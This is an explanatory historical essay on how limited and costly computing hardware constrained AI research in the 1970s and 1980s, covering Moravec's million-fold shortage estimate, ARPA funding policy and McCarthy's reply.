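# Why AI research of the 1970s and 1980s ran on too little computing power, and how hardware has shaped AI progress since

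## Computing power, its price, and what a researcher actually gets

Researchers have pursued artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s mainly by writing programs for digital computers, so the speed, memory and price of those computers limit what they can try. Between 1960 and 1990, the computing power that a given sum could buy grew about a hundred-thousandfold. Yet the roboticist Hans Moravec, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), put the power available to a typical AI program at around one million instructions per second throughout those thirty years. He argued that AI researchers had moved to cheaper and cheaper machines, so almost all of the gain went into lower prices instead of faster programs.

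As a doctoral student, Moravec spent nine years at Stanford University's AI laboratory, where he worked on robot vision with a cart the size of a card table. The cart carried a television camera, and a large computer controlled it by radio. *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980) reports that the cart covered about one metre every ten to fifteen minutes, because it stopped after each metre while the computer processed a new set of pictures. A 20-metre indoor course took about five hours. While still a student, Moravec argued in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) that AI's machines were about a million times less powerful than its goals required.

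### Measuring a computer

A computer runs a program as a series of elementary instructions, such as adding two numbers or copying one into memory. Its speed can be measured in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An internal clock paces the work, so the number of instructions per second is the clock rate divided by the average number of clock ticks per instruction. A processor whose clock ticks ten million times a second, and which averages ten ticks per instruction, runs at one MIPS. By convention, the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer from 1977, is rated at one MIPS. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated that it was about 150 million times as fast as a person calculating by hand.

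The unit is rough, since one machine's instruction may do more than another's. To compare unlike machines Moravec devised a formula, which Nordhaus reproduces:

computing power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

The numerator estimates how much information one instruction handles, and the denominator is the average time per operation for a mix of seven additions to one multiplication. Doubling the memory adds only one to the numerator, while halving both the addition and multiplication times doubles the result, so speed matters much more than memory. The measure is too rough for a factor of two between machines to mean much, but a factor of a thousand is a large difference.

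People who run scientific calculations or neural networks usually count in FLOP instead. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as 3.7 × 0.25. Nordhaus's conversion ratios imply that a one-MIPS machine performs about 300,000 FLOP per second.

Either unit can describe a rate or a total. A researcher can make up for a low rate with a longer run, but only up to a point. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. At one MIPS the same run would have taken 250 weeks, or nearly five years.

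Memory, which holds a computer's program and data, sets a separate limit. Moravec observed that computers have kept roughly one megabyte of memory for each million instructions per second (MIPS) of speed, enough to take the machine about a second to run through. The PDP-10, the standard machine of AI laboratories in the 1970s, was close to this ratio, with a speed of about 1 MIPS and, in the configuration Moravec described, about 1.2 megabytes of memory. A single picture of a million points, at one byte per point, would have nearly filled that memory.

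Few researchers had a PDP-10 to themselves. Under time-sharing, many people sat at terminals connected to one computer, which switched rapidly among their programs. In his 1976 essay, Moravec estimated that sharing left each user about a tenth of the machine's power. Writing in a high-level language, which is easier for people but less efficient than hand-tuned machine instructions, cut that by another factor of ten. An interpreter, which works out the meaning of each statement as the program runs, could leave the user with a thousandth of the machine's power. A one-MIPS computer then gave the user the equivalent of about a thousand well-chosen instructions per second.

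### Two kinds of AI program

The shortage of computing power held back some kinds of program more than others. In symbolic AI, people write down facts and rules as explicit symbols, and the program combines them to reach conclusions or plans. A rule might be "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis", and applying it takes very few instructions. A program needs far more when it has to search through many combinations. By Moravec's figures, chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions for each position they examined, which works out to about sixty positions a second at one MIPS.

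Still, a symbolic programmer could hope to get by on a modest machine by replacing search with knowledge. John McCarthy, a founder of the Stanford laboratory, took a strong form of this view. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that "present computers well enough programmed" could achieve human-level intelligence.

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. It learns the strengths of the connections from examples, so nobody has to write the rules. Each time the network processes an example, the computer must perform roughly one multiplication for every connection, and learning requires many passes through the examples, with small adjustments to the strengths along the way. A network with a million connections that needs a hundred passes through 10,000 training examples would require a trillion multiplications, not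 counting the adjustments. A one-MIPS computer would need nearly twelve days for this, even if it did one multiplication per instruction and nothing else. A user with a tenth of the machine's time would wait about four months.

Moravec saw the same divide between hand-written programs and learning programs in general, including neural networks. He wrote that carefully hand-crafted code gave the best results at one MIPS, but at 100 MIPS a program could weigh its input against so many hypotheses, with so many adjustable numbers, that learning set those numbers better than programmers could. In his example, the good programs for reading printed text in the late 1980s, when widely available computers reached 10 MIPS, relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS. This is a correlation across a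 few applications, and ideas about learning were also improving then, but the arithmetic above gives a reason to expect it.

### Moore's law

People often explain the growth of computing power by Moore's law, which is a narrower claim about how many components an integrated circuit should hold to minimize the cost of each. Integrated circuits, or chips, are pieces of silicon that each hold many transistors and other components. Gordon Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, which made them, when he published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but past a certain number, defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Moore estimated that the number with the lowest cost per component was about 50 in 1965. He observed that it had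 been doubling roughly every year and expected that pace to last at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975.

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, which he had co-founded, calculated in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) that the number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, finer lines for about 32, and better device and circuit designs, which wasted less of the chip's surface, for the remaining factor of about 100. The newest memory designs already packed their components almost as densely as possible, so Moore expected better design to contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

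Moore's forecast has since acquired other meanings. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) traces how engineers and journalists applied the name "Moore's Law" first to components per chip, then to the density of memory chips and later to the speed of processors. In the most popular version, chip performance doubles every 18 months. Even Nordhaus attributes an 18-month forecast to Moore, although Moore's 1975 text gave a doubling time of two years.

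A chip's speed does not depend only on how many components it has. Mollick noted that design improvements raised the speed of Intel's 486 processor from 20 MIPS in 1989 to 41 MIPS in 1991 with the same number of transistors. Transistor counts and speed did rise together for decades, because smaller transistors can switch faster. This ended when processor clocks stopped getting faster, which the blog The Shape of Code dates to 2007.

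Computation began getting cheaper before integrated circuits existed. Nordhaus found that the cost of a computation fell at 37 percent a year from 1945 to 1980, so it took a little under two years to halve. Vacuum tubes and single transistors produced the first part of that fall.

### What the money bought

Price-performance, the computing speed per dollar of hardware, is what matters to a laboratory with a budget. Moravec measured it in MIPS per $1,000. His hundred-thousandfold increase follows from the doubling times in Moravec (1998), *Power and Presence*, which were two years up to 1980 and 18 months during the 1980s. Nordhaus used 235 observations to fit a separate rate of decline in the cost of computing for each decade, and compounding his rates gives almost the same result.

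| Period | Gain per dollar from Moravec's doubling times | Gain per dollar from Nordhaus's yearly rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 to 1980 | about 1,000-fold | about 930-fold |
| 1980 to 1990 | about 100-fold | about 120-fold |
| 1960 to 1990 | about 100,000-fold | about 110,000-fold |

The agreement between Nordhaus's and Moravec's figures looks slightly stronger than it is, because Nordhaus used Moravec's formula as one of his measures of speed and corrected prices for inflation. The gains were also less even than a steady doubling. On Nordhaus's rates, computing power per dollar grew only about ninefold between 1975 and 1985, then about fortyfold in the next five years. He could not explain the slow growth before 1985. An AI laboratory that bought a machine in the early 1980s had therefore seen much less of the improvement than Moravec's smooth curve implies.

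The magazine *COMPUTE!* (1992) estimated that a desktop machine offered 41 times the performance of the 1977 VAX at one-sixtieth of the price, or nearly 2,500 times the performance per dollar after fifteen years. The cost of computing has continued to fall fast, although *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found a slower decline since the mid-2010s.

When price-performance improves, manufacturers can sell a faster machine at the old price or a similar machine at a lower one. In the 1960s and 1970s they often chose to lower the price. Moravec listed small computers at $100,000 in 1962, $10,000 in 1968 and $1,000 in 1974. A buyer who took the cheaper machine each time got most of the improvement as savings rather than speed.

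### A researcher's share

All this comes together in a simple identity:

computing power per researcher = machine spending per researcher × computing power per dollar

Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million per researcher on hardware, and that buys one MIPS. If price-performance doubles every two years, then after twenty years, or ten doublings, $1 million buys about 1,000 MIPS. If spending per researcher has fallen a thousandfold over that time, to $1,000, each researcher still has about one MIPS. If it has fallen only tenfold, each has about 100. Doubling every two years is a gain of 41 percent a year, which a 29 percent annual cut in spending per researcher would cancel.

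The identity also shows a weakness in Moravec's comparison, which uses the speed of the whole machine and ignores how many people shared it. If ten researchers share a one-MIPS computer that cost $1 million, each accounts for $100,000 of spending and gets, on average, a tenth of a MIPS. If each later has a one-MIPS workstation that cost $10,000, Moravec's measure stays at one MIPS, but each researcher's share has risen tenfold. Moravec knew that people liked having their own computers and avoiding the delays of time-sharing. Correcting for sharing weakens his claim but doesn't overturn it, because a tenfold gain is still very small compared with a hundred-thousandfold improvement in what money could buy.

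Machine spending per researcher is the total machine budget divided by the number of people who depend on it. It falls when sponsors cut the budget or when the field grows on a steady budget. If a laboratory doubles its staff on a fixed hardware budget, each person's share halves, even though no one decided to spend less on AI. Moravec (1998), in *The big freeze*, a chart from his book *Robot*, blamed both causes. AI's computers became cheaper and more numerous while its funding decreased, and he called the effect "dilution".

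## 1956 to 1975: how AI research was paid for, and why its sponsors became stricter

AI's first sponsor, the Rockefeller Foundation, paid mainly for people rather than machines. In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues asked it to support a summer project on machine intelligence at Dartmouth College. The foundation gave $7,500, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for American computing. Most of the grant covered salaries and expenses for the academics who came in 1956, while companies paid for their own staff.

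Running programs required a computer as well as a summer's salaries. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to Dartmouth to report on the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. Graduate students first ran it without a computer, using cards to stand for the data, according to Skinner's *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* (2012). The computer version ran on the Johnniac at the RAND Corporation, a research institute set up to serve the US Air Force, which had paid for the machine. Clifford Shaw, a RAND programmer, had to fit the program into the Johnniac's tiny memory, according to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM.

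IBM might have become a civilian alternative to military funding. Its researchers took part in the Dartmouth project, and the company later welcomed McCarthy to its laboratories, but around 1960 an internal report strongly opposed broad support for AI. The federal government paid for roughly three-quarters of American computing before 1960, by the National Research Council's estimate, and did so mainly for defence. When McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the late 1950s, a military-funded electronics laboratory gave them "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch", the machine that punched programs onto cards.

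### How four laboratories came to depend on ARPA

AI funding grew much larger after the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Defense Department, opened an office for computing research in 1962. The office's first director, J.C.R. Licklider, argued that AI was a key to better command-and-control systems, which commanders use to follow events and direct their forces. Project MAC, an ARPA-funded project on time-sharing at MIT, had $2.3 million a year and spent about a third of it on AI, with few specific objectives. That share, roughly $770,000 a year, was a hundred times the Dartmouth grant.

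ARPA also built up AI research at the Carnegie Institute of Technology (later Carnegie Mellon University), where Newell and Simon worked, and at Stanford, where McCarthy started a laboratory in 1963. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) followed in 1966 with an AI centre that built a robot called Shakey. The National Research Council describes a two-tier system, with these four institutions at the top and nine other universities below them. In 1965 ARPA raised Stanford's allocation, and the university used the increase to upgrade its computers and start five large team projects.

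Most other sponsors gave too little for work of this kind. Edward Feigenbaum, who came to Stanford in 1965, led the early development of DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. In *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (Aspray, 1989), he said that the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency for basic science, typically gave a project $25,000 to $35,000 a year at the time, and $75,000 at most. He considered this far too little to build large experimental systems, since it would pay for perhaps one research scientist, one student and part of a professor's salary. His ARPA budget grew from about $200,000 to about $800,000, and at one point Licklider told him to double his request.

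One important civilian buyer of computers was the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had a division that funded expensive shared equipment. The division paid for a time-sharing system at Stanford's medical school in about 1966, and later for a PDP-10 that AI researchers in medicine and biology around the country used over ARPA's computer network. Feigenbaum estimated that NIH's support for this computer and for DENDRAL easily came to a million dollars a year. But outside scientists reviewed every application, and each renewal took him about half a year of work. A laboratory that worked on robots or chess would have struggled to get a computer this way, because NIH was paying for research in medicine and biology.

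ARPA asked for much less. Feigenbaum called his early proposals "little more than a handshake". In them he briefly stated what he thought was important and roughly how he would pursue it, and nobody objected if he switched to a better problem halfway through the year. These terms suited the purchase of computers, which a laboratory keeps for years and uses for whatever comes up. DENDRAL needed a lot of computer time, and Feigenbaum expected to get it from a PDP-6, the PDP-10's predecessor, that McCarthy was acquiring for his laboratory. Feigenbaum did not remember worrying about computer time.

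### Early warnings

Machine translation showed how quickly a field with few sponsors could lose its funding. The Defense Department, the NSF and the Central Intelligence Agency had sponsored a scientific panel, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to review progress in the field. In 1966 the committee reported that it saw no near prospect of useful machine translation, and American funding for the work dried up. The cut fell on translation projects and not on ARPA's main AI laboratories, but those laboratories also had few sponsors. Communications of the ACM attributes AI's vulnerability to its concentration in a few places, its need for large and expensive computers, and above all its failure to produce anything with clear commercial potential that might have attracted other sponsors.

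The first change at ARPA was administrative. Much of its AI funding had been part of larger programmes such as Project MAC, where few people outside the computing office could see how much there was. Lawrence Roberts, who took charge of the office in 1969, set up a formal AI programme with its own subprogrammes and budget line. Defense Department officials and members of Congress could now see what AI cost, and the office had to justify it to them. Researchers began to feel constrained, but the National Research Council found that funding for Carnegie, MIT and Stanford did not stop or "even diminish much". Demand for interim reports and tangible results did increase.

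That finding does not refute Moravec, who blamed the shortage of computing power partly on decreasing funds. It concerns the total going to three universities, and a laboratory can receive the same total while spending less of it on machines. Enrolments at the AI centres also grew rapidly during ARPA's first decade of funding, so a steady sum had to serve more people.

Feigenbaum recalled that Stephen Lukasik, ARPA's director in the early 1970s, bluntly asked him what AI had done for him lately. Feigenbaum and an ARPA programme manager, Steve Crocker, spent months exchanging drafts of a long reply over the network, with DENDRAL as the main example. In about 1972, at a meeting of ARPA's leading researchers, Lukasik drew the funding curve of a normal ARPA project, which fell to zero after five years. He then drew a horizontal line for AI, which he called his long-term investment, and so promised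 the researchers continued funding. Feigenbaum warned that his view was centred on Stanford, and researchers at other laboratories may credit other programs with saving the field.

### The Mansfield Amendment

Congress added a legal condition to military research funding during the Vietnam War, when many people worried about the military's influence over universities. Historians call it the Mansfield Amendment, after Senator Mike Mansfield, but disagree about its date and scope. The National Research Council dates it to 1969 and applies it to the whole Defense Department. Communications of the ACM dates it to 1973 and describes it as a ban on ARPA funding for work without a direct military use.

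The statute supports the earlier date and the wider scope. In *Public Law 91-121* (1969), the U.S. Congress restricted all defence research that used money authorized by that act, which covered a single fiscal year. Eleven months later, *Public Law 91-441* (1970) set a looser test and applied it to more money.

| | November 1969 | October 1970 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money covered | Funds authorized by that act, for fiscal year 1970 | Defense Department funds authorized by that act or any other |
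| Link required | "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation" | "a potential relationship to a military function or operation" |
| Who judges the link | Not stated | The Secretary of Defense |

The "potential relationship" requirement was easy to meet, since almost any advance in computing might be useful to an army one day. The famous strict wording governed only one year's money, so it can't by itself explain a decade of pressure on AI. In the 1970 law, Congress also called for more government support of basic research, with a larger share coming through the NSF.

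Even in that year the law did little direct harm to ARPA's projects. In June 1970 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported to Mansfield on how the military had applied the law. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship of Research* covers about 6,600 basic research projects of the Army, Navy and Air Force, of which the services disqualified 434. Only 220 of those involved fiscal year 1970 money, totalling $8.8 million, or about 2 percent of the research funds available. The eventual loss was larger, because many of these projects would probably have received more money in later years. The Navy dropped its programmes in fundamental and particle physics, and the Air Force cancelled 26 of its 27 projects in nuclear physics.

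ARPA disqualified no projects. The GAO noted that ARPA used fewer levels of review than the services and read the law more broadly. ARPA's director told a congressional committee that he and his deputy had already reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968, looking for work that would make a real military difference. He said the law's main effect was that ARPA now had to explain each project's military relevance in writing. From January 1970, every request for a new or extended project had to include a section on this.

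One project the auditors questioned, based at two universities, was developing computer tools for behavioural scientists. ARPA had given it about $4.1 million and planned to give another $5.5 million. The auditors thought that the NSF might be a more suitable sponsor, since the tools were not meant for any particular military problem. ARPA could evidently still pay for general-purpose computing work under the strict rule, but it had to defend the expense.

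Feigenbaum told Aspray that he and his colleagues at Stanford knew next to nothing about the military, and that their attempts at the new statements of relevance were silly. ARPA's staff agreed and wrote the statements themselves, and the researchers never saw them. Students later obtained some of the statements under the Freedom of Information Act and confronted McCarthy with military purposes he had never heard of. Even so, Feigenbaum dated the start of ARPA's bureaucracy to the amendment, which he called "the end of Eden", though he thought it was a small step and that many more followed.

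### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In Britain, critics questioned AI's methods as well as its usefulness. The Science Research Council, which funded British university science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. Communications of the ACM reports that the council specifically wanted grounds to withdraw money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre. In his 1973 report, Lighthill supported practical automation and the use of computers to study the brain. He opposed combining the two into a general science of machine intelligence, and was especially harsh about robots.

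Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". The number of ways to combine a program's facts grows far faster than the number of facts, so a method that works on a small demonstration can fail on a realistic problem. Suppose a program has ten options at each step of a plan. It then has a million possible six-step plans and ten billion possible ten-step plans. At a thousand instructions per plan, a one-MIPS computer could check all the six-step plans in about 17 minutes, but would need nearly four months for the ten-step ones. A machine a million times faster could check plans only six steps longer in the same time.

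If all of AI were like this, the millionfold increase in computing power that Moravec thought was missing would hardly help. At about the same time, computer scientists were also finding that many central problems in planning, reasoning and game playing were "NP-complete" or worse. This means that for every known method that solves all cases, the running time in the worst cases grows explosively with the size of the problem.

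But faster hardware and better methods reinforce each other. If knowledge of the subject lets the program discard all but two of the ten options at each step, the same million-fold increase in speed lets it search about twenty steps further instead of six. And in some tasks the work doesn't grow exponentially at all. Many operations on a television picture take work roughly proportional to the number of points in it, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle about a thousand times as many points. Running a neural network with more connections scales the same way. Lighthill's objection was strong against programs that searched blindly through combinations, but much weaker against the robot vision that Moravec was working on.

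How far the report affected American funding is disputed. According to the National Research Council, it raised questions in Washington, and the Defense Department then set up a panel to assess ARPA's AI programme. The panel, which included leading AI researchers, raised some of the same questions. ARPA (renamed DARPA in 1972) then moved money from robotics to research with a definite mission. SRI, which had committed itself heavily to robots, suffered most. But the AI researcher Saul Amarel maintained that the report "didn't affect this country", and according to Communications of the ACM, it is unclear whether an attack on one British laboratory set off a wider collapse. The evidence for a move away from robotics is stronger than the evidence for a general fall in funding. The field as a whole did not shrink, as membership of its main American professional group nearly tripled between 1973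 and 1978.

### Heilmeier's questions

George Heilmeier, a former research manager at the electronics company RCA, ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977. He became known for the questions he asked anyone proposing a project, which were later called the Heilmeier Catechism. The National Academy of Engineering's *Memorial Tributes* (2017) lists them. A researcher had to explain the aim without jargon and say what was new in the approach, who would care, and what difference success would make. Heilmeier also asked how much the project would cost, how long it would take, and what "exams" would check progress at the midpoint and the end.

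In the spring of 1975 he told the computing office to turn much of its university AI work towards tests on real military problems. The jobs he considered useful included reading Morse code through noise, picking key words out of continuous speech and helping with sonar. He wanted agencies such as the NSF to take on more of the basic research. The office's overall AI budget was to stay level for now, but it had to cover applications too. A laboratory could therefore avoid a budget cut and still have less to spend on open-ended work and the machines for it.

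Heilmeier also tightened his control over the people who gave out the money. Heads of the computing office had traditionally chosen their own successors. According to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, Heilmeier instead picked David Russell, an Army colonel, to follow Licklider, who had returned for a second term. He also stopped the office from developing and supporting basic research programmes on its own authority.

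Feigenbaum told Aspray that Heilmeier had been "quite harsh on AI" and that getting proposals past him was rough, but he recalled small budget cuts or none. He misremembered Heilmeier's directorship as running from 1973 to 1975, and he spoke only for his own group, which had DENDRAL and a medical program to show to sceptics. A robotics group might have remembered the period differently. Skinner describes Heilmeier more kindly, as a mediator who worked effectively with AI's leaders to keep the field both research-oriented and capable of applications. The two accounts are compatible, because if Heilmeier did protect AI's budget inside the Defense Department, he did it by demanding results that military officers could recognize.

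### Justifying a larger computer

These demands suited a project with an end product much better than a request for a larger general-purpose computer. The laboratory could easily state the computer's high price, but it would have had more trouble naming a military user who would benefit or a test the computer could pass midway through the project. A program that picked key words out of speech could pass such a test. A research director with money to spare therefore had good reason to hire programmers to get that program working on the existing computer.

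The time limits also discouraged spending on faster computers. Researchers may need years to find out what to do with a faster machine, and by then other people may be using it for other problems. This hardly mattered under ARPA's early handshake grants, because a laboratory could change its problem as it went along. Once a sponsor judged each project by its own results, the cost of the computer counted against the project that asked for it, while much of the benefit went to work that nobody had proposed yet.

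The evidence for this effect on computers is indirect. Feigenbaum complained about paperwork and delay, but did not describe a sponsor refusing him a machine. Large purchases also remained possible. NIH bought its PDP-10 in these years, and ARPA paid millions for the behavioural scientists' computer tools while the strict wording of 1969 was in force. In both cases the applicants could name a definite group who needed computing for work they were already doing. A laboratory that wanted far more power than its present programs could use, to find out what might become possible, could not name such a group or promise a result by a given date.

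## 1976: Moravec's estimate of the shortage, and why he thought nobody mentioned it

Moravec wrote *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* in May 1976, a year after Heilmeier's instructions to DARPA's computing office. He derived the million-fold shortage in two ways, forecast that falling prices would end it within ten years, and sketched a computer that could take advantage of the lower prices. In a closing section headed "Bombast", he explained why he thought his colleagues avoided the subject.

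### Power before theory

Moravec began with the fact that vertebrates and mollusks evolved large brains separately. He described a film in which an octopus, after many failed attempts, pulled the cork out of a fishbowl to get at the lobster inside. He reasoned that if evolution had produced intelligence more than once by trial and error, engineers should be able to produce it too.

Moravec compared AI with aviation before the aeroplane. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but inventors such as Samuel Langley, who built steam-powered aircraft, found it "heartbreakingly difficult" because their engines were too weak for their weight. With enough power, Moravec wrote, "a shingle will fly". Builders could then learn aerodynamics from aeroplanes that flew badly, which was quicker than working out the ideal wing beforehand. He thought AI researchers were taking the slower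 route. Because they lacked computing power, they spent their effort looking for methods that needed little of it, sometimes with no evidence that such methods existed.

A faster computer would let researchers run rival schemes that were too slow to try, compare them and improve the better ones. Compilers, which translate a programmer's text into machine instructions, could also use more computation to make those instructions efficient. Moravec expected the first results to be clumsy but useful for building their successors.

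The aircraft analogy makes it plausible that AI needed more computing power. It gives less support to the idea that computing power was most of what AI needed, since a builder with a strong engine still has to work out how to steer. An aircraft designer can also calculate the lift a given weight requires, but nobody had a formula for the computing power that intelligence requires, so Moravec had to infer it from nervous systems.

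### The estimate from vision

Biologists had studied the layers of nerve cells near the retina in some detail. These cells perform simple operations on every part of a picture, such as detecting edges or motion. Moravec assumed that the rest of the visual system works just as intensively, with each layer operating on the output of the one before. He took the size of the picture from the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. He took the number of layers from the visual cortex, which he put at a thousand times the thickness of the tissue that performs one operation. At ten pictures a second, this gives:

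1,000 operations per picture × 10 pictures per second = 10,000 million-point operations per second

On the computer side, he considered a carefully hand-coded operation that subtracts from each point the average of its surroundings. A PDP-10 needed at least 10 seconds to do this to a picture of 256 by 256 points, or about 150 instructions per point at one MIPS. A picture of a million points would take 160 seconds. The computer was therefore too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. Moravec reduced this by roughly a factor of ten, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, and arrived at 100,000 PDP-10s. A program in interpreted Lisp, a language popular in AI research, would need 10 to 100 times as many.

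The estimate's weakest step is extrapolating from the retina to the cortex. Robin Hanson and several other readers later debated a revised version of the estimate with Moravec in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). One of them, Anders Sandberg, objected that the retina is highly optimized and fairly uniform, so it may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. Moravec agreed that the retina was atypical and said he would use another structure if he had convincing computer programs to compare it with.

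### The estimate from neurons

To estimate the power of the whole nervous system, Moravec needed a measure that applied to both brains and computers. He took one from information theory, in which a system is more informative the harder it is to predict. If a system can move to any of N equally likely states in a time t, its power on this measure is log₂(N) ÷ t, in bits per second. A stationary rock scores about zero because its next state is easy to predict.

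In one microsecond a PDP-10 could execute one of 32 instructions, using one of 16 fast registers and one of about 262,000 memory locations. That makes 2²⁷ combinations, or 27 million bits a second. Many instructions have the same effect whatever order they run in, and correcting for this brought the figure down to 8.5 million. With some allowance for data arriving from disks, Moravec settled on a maximum of 10 million. For the brain he assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off once a millisecond:

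40 billion bits × 1,000 per second = 40 trillion bits per second

Dividing this by 10 million gives a ratio of 4 million, and dividing it by the uncorrected 27 million gives about 1.5 million. Moravec called the difference "about a million".

Moravec admitted that his assumptions were "not unassailable". He assumed that all the brain's processing happens in neurons and their connections, that the brain uses its neurons efficiently, and that a neuron is simple enough to describe as either firing or not firing. The number of neurons was also uncertain, and elsewhere in the essay he wrote that animals of near-human intelligence have 100 billion.

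More seriously, the measure counts any unpredictable change as computation. A device that only flipped 40 billion coins a thousand times a second would score as highly as a human brain. Moravec also rated the brain by its parts but the PDP-10 by its instructions. When he rated a computer by its parts too, assuming it had 100,000 devices that could each switch in a tenth of a microsecond, he got a trillion bits a second, only 40 times less than for the brain.

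Moravec pointed out that a programmer could use all this switching only by rewiring the machine for each new task. That is a fair answer for a working laboratory, but it also means that much of the million-fold gap came from how engineers organize general-purpose computers, and that special-purpose hardware might close part of it. By the time of the exchange with Hanson and Sandberg, he no longer thought counting neural switching events was a very useful way to measure computation.

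*Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), the popular version of the essay, presents the factor of a million as the result of two different calculations. Their agreement is weaker than it looks, because one concerns vision alone and the other the whole brain, and either could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Still, Moravec's argument that robot vision was short of computing power does not depend on the exact number. If the visual estimate of 1.6 million were a thousand times too high, a PDP-10 would still be 1,600 times too slow to see as people do.

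### A million processors for a million dollars

Moravec proposed to close the gap with many small processors. In bulk, an LSI-11 processor with a little memory cost less than $500, and he estimated that another $500 of memory would make it a respectable machine, somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. At about $1,000 each, a thousand machines would cost $1 million, and the million that he thought would match a human brain would cost $1 billion.

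The price of an electronic function had fallen tenfold every five years, and faster whenever a product such as the transistor radio or the pocket calculator opened a mass market. Manufacturers were starting to put processors into stoves, washing machines and televisions, with cars soon to follow. Moravec therefore forecast that the cost of computing would fall a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that. This thousandfold drop would bring the price of human equivalence down to $1 million by 1986.

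Separate computers are of little use for a single problem, so Moravec devoted much of the essay to connecting them. He adapted a sorting network designed by the engineer K. E. Batcher. Each processor has a numbered address and can send one message at a time, marked with a destination and a priority. The network consists of many small units, each of which compares two messages and sends the one with the lower number to one output and the one with the higher number to the other. After enough comparisons, all the messages for the same processor are grouped together, with the most urgent first. The network delivers the first message in each group and notifies the senders of the rest that their messages did not get through.

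Moravec calculated that 1,024 processors would have a delivery time of one or two microseconds and need about four chips each. A million processors would need about 13 chips each. He thought a thousand processors would do if each was fast enough, so nobody would have to build the million-processor version in the coming decade.

He also sketched how people might program such a computer. In his version of Lisp, a processor working out a function of three quantities would pass each quantity to a free processor, wait for the three answers and combine them. Those processors could divide their own work the same way. This method suits a search that branches into many possibilities at every step, but it helps little with a calculation where each step needs the result of the last. Moravec called his software plans "only partly baked" and wanted to build a moderate-sized machine to find out what was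 wrong with them.

His price forecast was much too optimistic. A million PDP-10 equivalents for $1 million works out to one dollar each. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, wrote that computers of about one MIPS cost tens of thousands of dollars in the mid-1980s, and his price list in *Power and Presence* puts workstations of about that speed at $10,000 in the late 1980s.

This comparison exaggerates the error, because a workstation's price included a screen, software and the manufacturer's profit, while Moravec's forecast was for bare processors and memory bought in bulk. The gap between the price of parts and the price of a complete machine was already large in the 1970s. His parts cost $1,000, but according to Moravec a complete PDP-10 had cost about half a million dollars when new. The price of a complete one-MIPS machine fell from around $1 million in the 1970s to tens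 of thousands of dollars by the mid-1980s, a factor of between ten and a hundred. Nordhaus's rates give only a ninefold gain in computing per dollar between 1975 and 1985. On a like-for-like comparison, Moravec's thousandfold forecast was probably too high by a factor of ten to a hundred.

### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, replied within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, which he filed on 29 May 1976, he doubted the conclusions in general. He saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the existing computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He believed that well-programmed existing computers could be enough, though he was less sure of this for vision than for intelligence in general.

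But McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power" that Moravec proposed. A person can believe that a clever program for a slow computer exists and still expect to find it sooner with a fast computer. On this point the two men were closer than McCarthy's opening sentence suggests.

McCarthy's sharpest objection was to Moravec's statement that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems", which slow machines merely made impractical. McCarthy called this "simply false", and he used Moravec's own numbers to test it. If human vision applies 1,000 operations to a picture, and a PDP-10 takes 160 seconds for each, then the computer can process one picture completely in:

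1,000 × 160 seconds = 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours

The newer KL-10 model would need about 32,000 seconds, or nine hours. McCarthy said Moravec had already used several times 160,000 seconds of computer time, so he ought to be able to demonstrate the brute-force solution. McCarthy's figures left out the saving Moravec had allowed for skipping unnecessary operations, which McCarthy thought should be larger than a factor of 16. With a factor of 16, a PDP-10 would need less than three hours per picture and a KL-10 about half an hour.

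The test works because Moravec's million-fold gap was in speed, and a longer run can make up for that when nobody needs the answer at once. Nobody had produced such a demonstration, so nobody had a complete list of the thousand operations, ready to run. The time needed to run the finished program once could not explain this missing knowledge.

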